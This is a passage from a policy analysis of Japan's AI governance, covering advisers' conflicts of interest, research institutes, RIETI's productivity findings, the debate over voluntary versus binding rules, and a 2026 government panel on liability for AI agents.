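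In the discussion afterwards, participants noted that only one or two companies had gone through certification for a "smart" plant, and suggested better insurance terms as an incentive. They wanted to exclude special interests when industry groups write rules. One proposal was to run small trials in special zones and repeat them quickly, to find out whether a rule helped everyone or just one firm. Participants also warned that small groups meet their deadlines but can become closed without noticing, so they should publish their progress at fixed points.

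The government probably did not get its agile governance model from these discussions. METI's group had already described the model in the second version of *Governance Innovation*, published in July 2021, seven months before Yanagawa spoke. In both his talk and one Habuka gave JDLA in 2021, someone from METI's project was explaining its ideas to the association. Matsuo, who belonged to METI's group while he was president of JDLA, could have brought ideas from the association to METI, but neither session report traces a government proposal to the study group.

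### Advising the government from SoftBank's board

Matsuo joined SoftBank Group's board in June 2019, according to the company's *Biography* (2024). The group controls the chip designer Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Its *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors, Audit & Supervisory Board Members* (2026) lists him as an external director from 24 June 2026, two days before the expert panel entrusted the Basic Plan to him.

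The overlap exists in practice. In November 2026, SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, gave its views on the new AI law to a working group under Matsuo's panel. Matsuo also belongs to a government working group that discusses how to promote investment in AI and semiconductors.

SoftBank calls Matsuo an "independent officer", a stock-exchange category for outside directors whose interests are unlikely to conflict with those of ordinary shareholders. This status does not make him independent of SoftBank when he advises the government.

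JDLA runs examinations and accredits courses, so it stands to gain when the state promotes AI training. A JDLA director also sat on the AI Policy Study Group while Matsuo chaired it.

Government rosters reveal little about these ties. The expert panel's minutes list only Matsuo's university post, as does the education ministry's *New AI and Semiconductor Working Group* (2026), although it lists both of Murakami's jobs, at the insurer Sompo and at the AI Safety Institute. The panel's operating rules do not require members to declare interests or to leave the room when those interests come up. But the rules supplement a cabinet order and a founding decision, which may impose such duties.

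Matsuo discloses the posts in his own slides. The government also wants advisers who know the industry, and the panel openly includes executives from Sakana AI, ABEJA, Sony and NEC. Under Matsuo, the panel outlined a bill with penalties for providers of highly capable AI, which does not fit a simple account of industry capture. But SoftBank would not necessarily lose from such a bill. SB Intuitions asked for foreign services to face the same treatment as Japanese ones, and public investment in AI could benefit the group whatever the rules.

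Nothing in the minutes shows that Matsuo favoured SoftBank. But with closed meetings and a roster that gives only his professorship, a reader of the minutes would not know to ask whether he had. The Cabinet Office could fix much of this by listing every member's company posts and recording recusals.

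## Research institutes and the dispute over binding AI rules

Funding raises the same questions about research institutes as company posts do about individual advisers. METI is RIETI's main funder, and money from boat racing paid for the Tokyo Foundation. Both seem to have been less involved in Japan's AI rules than an institute at the University of Tokyo whose researchers sit on several government panels.

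### RIETI and the Tokyo Foundation

RIETI started as a research department inside the trade ministry (METI). The government separated it in 2001 so that its researchers could assess existing policies neutrally and propose bold changes, according to 2013 METI slides. Its staff are no longer civil servants, but METI grants are still its main source of funds and it occupies a floor of a METI annex. RIETI (2025) listed 56 fellows in October 2025, with Kyoji Fukao as chairman and Eiichi Tomiura as president. Some part-time fellows have full-time government jobs and do their research off duty.

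Fukao writes in *Greetings from the RIETI Chairman* that RIETI's executives and programme directors have held regular talks with METI's bureaus since 2024. The talks make officials more likely to use the research, but they also give the ministry a chance to steer it. METI has asked RIETI to analyse whether subsidies work, which is a good question but requires the institute to evaluate its funder.

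The Tokyo Foundation is further from the state. The boat-racing industry and the body now called the Nippon Foundation endowed it in 1997, with the transport minister's authorisation. According to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Organization*, it had net assets of about 67 billion yen in March 2022 and an annual budget of about 2 billion. A 3% annual return would cover that budget, so the foundation should not need a ministry's grant. In January 2024 it was less independent of the Nippon Foundation, whose chairman was its honorary chair and whose president was one of its trustees.

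Mieko Nakabayashi, a Waseda University professor, became the foundation's president in 2025. In her *Message from the President*, she stresses the foundation's independence. She has herself been a member of parliament and served on a finance ministry council.

AI rules are a minor subject at the Tokyo Foundation, which organises its research around restoring Japan's dynamism, sustainability and relations with the world. Its older AI material includes slides by the researcher Mitsunaga, *Safe and Secure AI Use for Digital Transformation*, on biased data, attacks that fool a model and leaks of training data. The foundation also hosts a presentation by a METI official, Iino (2024), *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)*, but there it was passing on the ministry's advice rather than acting as an adviser.

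The economist Keiichiro Kobayashi links both institutes to the origins of agile governance. He was at the Tokyo Foundation when METI's *Governance Innovation ver. 2* (2021) listed him and Matsuo among the 24 members of its study group, and by October 2025 he was directing RIETI's programme on the macroeconomy and population ageing. The list does not record what he contributed, and one researcher's membership is weak evidence that either institute shaped the model. Christian Oberlaender of Halle University thinks the study group's own reports helped to establish agile governance by mobilising companies and officials and shaping their expectations. In *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, he also finds that the reports left a conflict between legal certainty and adaptability unresolved.

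### What RIETI has measured

RIETI's recent AI research is mostly about productivity and jobs. Morikawa (2026), in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that 34% of workers in Japan's machinery industry used AI at work at the end of 2025. Among those users, Morikawa put the average share of tasks involving AI at 12%, the efficiency gain at 20% and the resulting effect on productivity at 4%.

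Multiplying 12% by 20% gives only 2.4%. The averages can still be consistent if workers who use AI for more of their tasks also gain more on each task, which raises the mean. Averaged across all machinery workers, including the 66% who do not use AI, the 4% becomes about 1.4%. Continuing users gained more than new ones, perhaps because they improved with practice or because people who gained little stopped using AI.

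Morikawa estimated in *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026) that wider use of AI could raise productivity across the economy by around 0.2 percentage points over the next several years. That is large compared with current growth of under 0.5%, but he called it a mechanical calculation with considerable uncertainty. The case for light regulation depends partly on what Japan loses when companies don't use AI. On these figures, Japan would lose little from a short delay for safety testing at present levels of use, though Morikawa was not studying regulation, and faster progress in AI would increase the loss.

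Another RIETI study, Konishi and Kubo's *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs* (2026), used payment records, which are more reliable than asking companies whether they use AI. It followed about 87,000 small and medium-sized firms from 2022 to 2025 through their cloud accounting data. Adoption varied widely between industries, but firms in different industries started paying at about the same times, when developers released major new models, according to RIETI's *How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies*. Better products therefore seem to be a more important trigger than anything specific to an industry. The records miss people who use free chatbots, and firms with cloud accounting are probably more digital than most.

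In a third study, *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026) used patent applications to identify firms that develop AI. They found that total employment at these firms did not fall significantly, while the share of highly skilled workers rose. Patent data provide little information about the much larger number of companies that only buy AI.

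### The Institute for Future Initiatives and Arisa Ema

The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) writes about AI rules directly, and some of its authors sit on the panels that advise on them. The clearest case is Ema, an associate professor at the university, a director of JDLA and a member of the government's expert panel under Matsuo. The communications ministry's *AI Governance Study Group (28th Meeting)* (2025) and the minutes of METI's study group on civil liability also list a member named Ema.

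In March 2023, two months before the G7 summit in Hiroshima, IFI published its advice to the summit, *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023). The summit then launched the Hiroshima AI Process. But Japan had already proposed AI principles to the G7 in 2016, so the timing is weak evidence of IFI's influence.

That October, Ema, Habuka and four co-authors advised the government on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty that lets each country choose how to meet its obligations. IFI's *International Collaboration in AI Governance* asked the government to:

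- work out which parts of the treaty would need new Japanese laws
- develop a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems
- start planning an independent body with the authority and staff to monitor compliance.

This goes further than Habuka's usual reliance on existing laws, though the draft treaty would have let Japan assign monitoring to an existing institution.

By January 2026 Ema was focusing on incentives. In *Recommendations for Ensuring Appropriate AI through Transparency*, Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026) argued that major countries disagree too much about AI law to harmonise it soon. They wanted more companies to publish transparency reports voluntarily, partly because institutional investors can use them. Shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023. Investors are useful allies, but they care mainly about harm that affects the share price, and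 they have less influence over unlisted start-ups.

Fumiko Kudo, the first author, had been a member of the AI Policy Study Group, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Meeting of the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group* (2025). IFI therefore had a direct route into government through people who already took part in its policy discussions. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a paper changed officials' minds or restated what its authors had already discussed with them.

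### The case that voluntary rules work

The dispute over binding rules is about how much companies will do without being required to. Jiji Press reported that the AI Policy Study Group decided in December 2024 that the law should cover only matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily.

Kyoko Yoshinaga, who teaches at Keio University, thinks the guidelines will have considerable effect. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), she argues that Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines because they could otherwise damage their reputation, lose government support or face stricter regulation later. The government also invites leading firms onto the commissions that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits those firms to the result. She says many technology companies were already following the three earlier sets of guidelines that the ministries merged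 into the AI Guidelines for Business.

She adds that Japan does not rely on soft law alone. For example, operators of high-speed trading algorithms must register and manage their risks, and the Digital Agency's 2025 procurement guidance applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to government contracts. Procurement puts more pressure than reputation on any company that wants public work, because the buyer can ask for evidence before signing a contract.

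Two of the pressures Yoshinaga describes work only under certain conditions. A company's reputation suffers only if someone discovers what it did, and a company can easily hide that it skipped a safety test. Fear of later regulation works only while companies believe the government might regulate. The force of voluntary rules therefore depends partly on the possibility of binding ones, so a government that promised never to legislate would weaken its own guidance.

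Yoshinaga accepts that the approach rests on trust. She writes that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary rules cannot ensure responsible development and use. She also suggests reviving the principle of controllability, which Takaichi put forward in 2016 as communications minister. Some companies have refused to cooperate with government surveys, which partly meets Yoshinaga's condition for stronger measures. Their refusal leaves the government unable to tell whether their systems are safe, though it does not show that the systems are unsafe.

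### Where promotion reaches its limits

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's strategy in the journal *Risk Sciences* and agree with much of Yoshinaga's explanation. According to the publisher KeAi's summary, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, they say that official guidance, attention to reputation and close ties between ministries and business let voluntary guidelines act as real constraints.

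Their first reservation is about adoption. Since the AI Promotion Act passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply and company trials have approached international levels, but the gap in deployment between large and small firms has not narrowed. Wang says that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the money, technical staff or managerial authority needed to replace old systems and reorganise work.

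Wang and Yokoyama's second reservation matters more for safety. They think voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with severe consequences. Suppose a company with assets of 10 billion yen releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 1 trillion yen of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion yen a year, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the danger. But the company can lose only its 10 billion yen, so its own expected loss is 10 million yen a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compensation after a disaster would also be limited to what the company owns. For such risks, there is a good case for duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

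The November 2026 outline contains such a duty, but the reported maximum fine of 100 million yen is small for a leading developer. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a comparison presented to the working group lists maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU, and $1 million under American state laws such as California's. Even a binding Japanese law might therefore deter a large company more through embarrassment than through the fine.

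Some affected companies accept binding rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient, and supported government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It listed incident reports and a risk report every six months as possible legal duties. Google warned against a rigid approach. Neither company is neutral, since large developers can absorb reporting costs more easily than smaller rivals.

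Wang and Yokoyama also feared that a law focused on promoting AI might make regulation harder to add later. Within a month of the summary's publication, the working group had proposed binding duties, so the Act has not stopped the government from changing its approach. Still, according to the outline, the basic policy of promoting AI does not need to change, and no bill has reached the Diet yet.

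*On AI Regulation*, by Fumio Shimpo of Keio University, proposes a middle course that would respect companies' voluntary efforts but back them with a statute, an AI commission and technical standards that work as requirements in practice. A conformity assessment system would be at the centre. The proposal would add costs for companies, but an assessor could establish which of them were complying.

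### Compliance, trust and adoption

Neither Yoshinaga nor KeAi's summary gives a figure for how many companies follow the AI Guidelines for Business. Any figure would need careful interpretation because, under the guidelines, each company is meant to choose measures that suit its own risks, so two companies can do very different things and both say they comply. A questionnaire would mostly measure how companies see themselves, so auditors would have to check whether the chosen measures existed and worked.

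The evidence on whether companies take the non-binding guidelines seriously is mixed. The law firm One Asia Lawyers told clients in August 2026 that it would be a mistake to do nothing just because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties, and pointed them to the guidelines, by then in version 1.2. Law firms make money from this sort of advice, but they would struggle to sell it if clients saw no risk in ignoring guidance. But METI officials warned in August 2025 that companies might not follow good governance practices because the relationship between the guidelines and legal liability was unclear. A company has less reason to spend money on following the guidelines if doing so does not help it in court.

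METI's study group on civil liability tried to reduce that uncertainty by interpreting existing law. METI hired a consultancy, Mizuho Research & Technologies, to run the group and write its report, *Study on Civil Liability in the Use of AI* (2026). Outsiders can therefore also affect policy as private contractors.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses a 2024 Ipsos poll in which Japanese respondents were less hopeful about AI than people elsewhere in Asia. The article suggests that Japan's bleak economic outlook may be part of the reason. If so, stricter AI rules would not make people much more hopeful. The poll predates the AI Promotion Act, so it cannot show whether the Act increased trust. Wang and Yokoyama report that Japanese people score among the highest in international tests of AI knowledge but have the least confidence in their own understanding. Public education,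 one of the Act's main remedies, may therefore do little for trust if it only teaches more facts.

In March 2026 the research company Teikoku Databank surveyed 10,312 businesses and found that 34.5% used generative AI, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The share was 63.6% among companies with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. The overall rate is well below the 55.2% in the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, but this does not mean that use fell, because the two surveys covered different companies.

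The Teikoku figures support Wang and Yokoyama's point about company size, although one survey cannot show whether the gap is closing. They do not measure safety, since a company can use AI in every department while ignoring the guidelines, and another can count as a non-user because its managers read the guidelines and decided to wait.

### The liability panel of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a government panel began considering who should be responsible when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. The panel, led by Shishido, has 12 members and is part of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Its members include legal scholars, lawyers and AI executives, and five also sit on the council. The justice ministry, the Consumer Affairs Agency and METI send observers, Nihon Jiji Shimbun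 reported.

The secretariat gave the panel an example in which a user tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorises it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts. The parties are the user, the shop, the company that developed the ordering function and a separate company that provides the agent.

Under the Civil Code, a purchase made by a human assistant would bind the person the assistant represents if the assistant had authority to make it. Even if the assistant exceeded that authority, the purchase could still bind that person if the shop had good reason to believe the assistant was authorised. The shop could see a valid payment but probably not the 20,000-yen limit, which would favour the shop. But an AI system is not a legal person and cannot hold rights or duties, so it is unclear how far these rules apply.

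Who has to pay would affect how people use agents. If users always had to pay, they would give agents less authority or check each order. If shops had to take the goods back, they would want proof of the user's limit before accepting an order. The company providing the agent may be best placed to enforce a spending cap, but it would need the limit in a form its system could apply. The secretariat's paper lists duties for the user and both AI companies but does not specify who bears the cost.

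The panel will also consider insurance, accident investigations, activity logs, transactions between AI systems and whether victims could use the Product Liability Act. Several of these topics resemble parts of METI's 2022 liability scheme, though Nihon Jiji Shimbun did not list strict liability or deferred prosecution among them. The secretariat wants to prevent a "vacuum of responsibility" and keep humans ultimately responsible.

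The panel's other task is to decide how far AI may do work that the law reserves for qualified people, such as lawyers and tax accountants. The justice ministry set a precedent in August 2026 with guidance on legal services for businesses. Under this guidance, an AI service that helps review documents is generally lawful if its provider did not design it for disputes and has safeguards against improper use. A service that drafts court filings will generally fall under the restrictions. The guidance is close to the official reassurance that Matsuo wanted for cautious managers. The Japan Innovation Party has asked the government to issue similar guidance for other professions by the end of the year.

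The panel planned a second meeting for 3 December and a basic position on reserved work by the end of the month. Work on liability will continue into 2027, with a report as early as June. The panel may recommend new legislation or only a guide to the Civil Code, which would clarify existing hard law without adding to it. The penalties bill is a much more definite move towards hard law and does not depend on the liability panel's decision.
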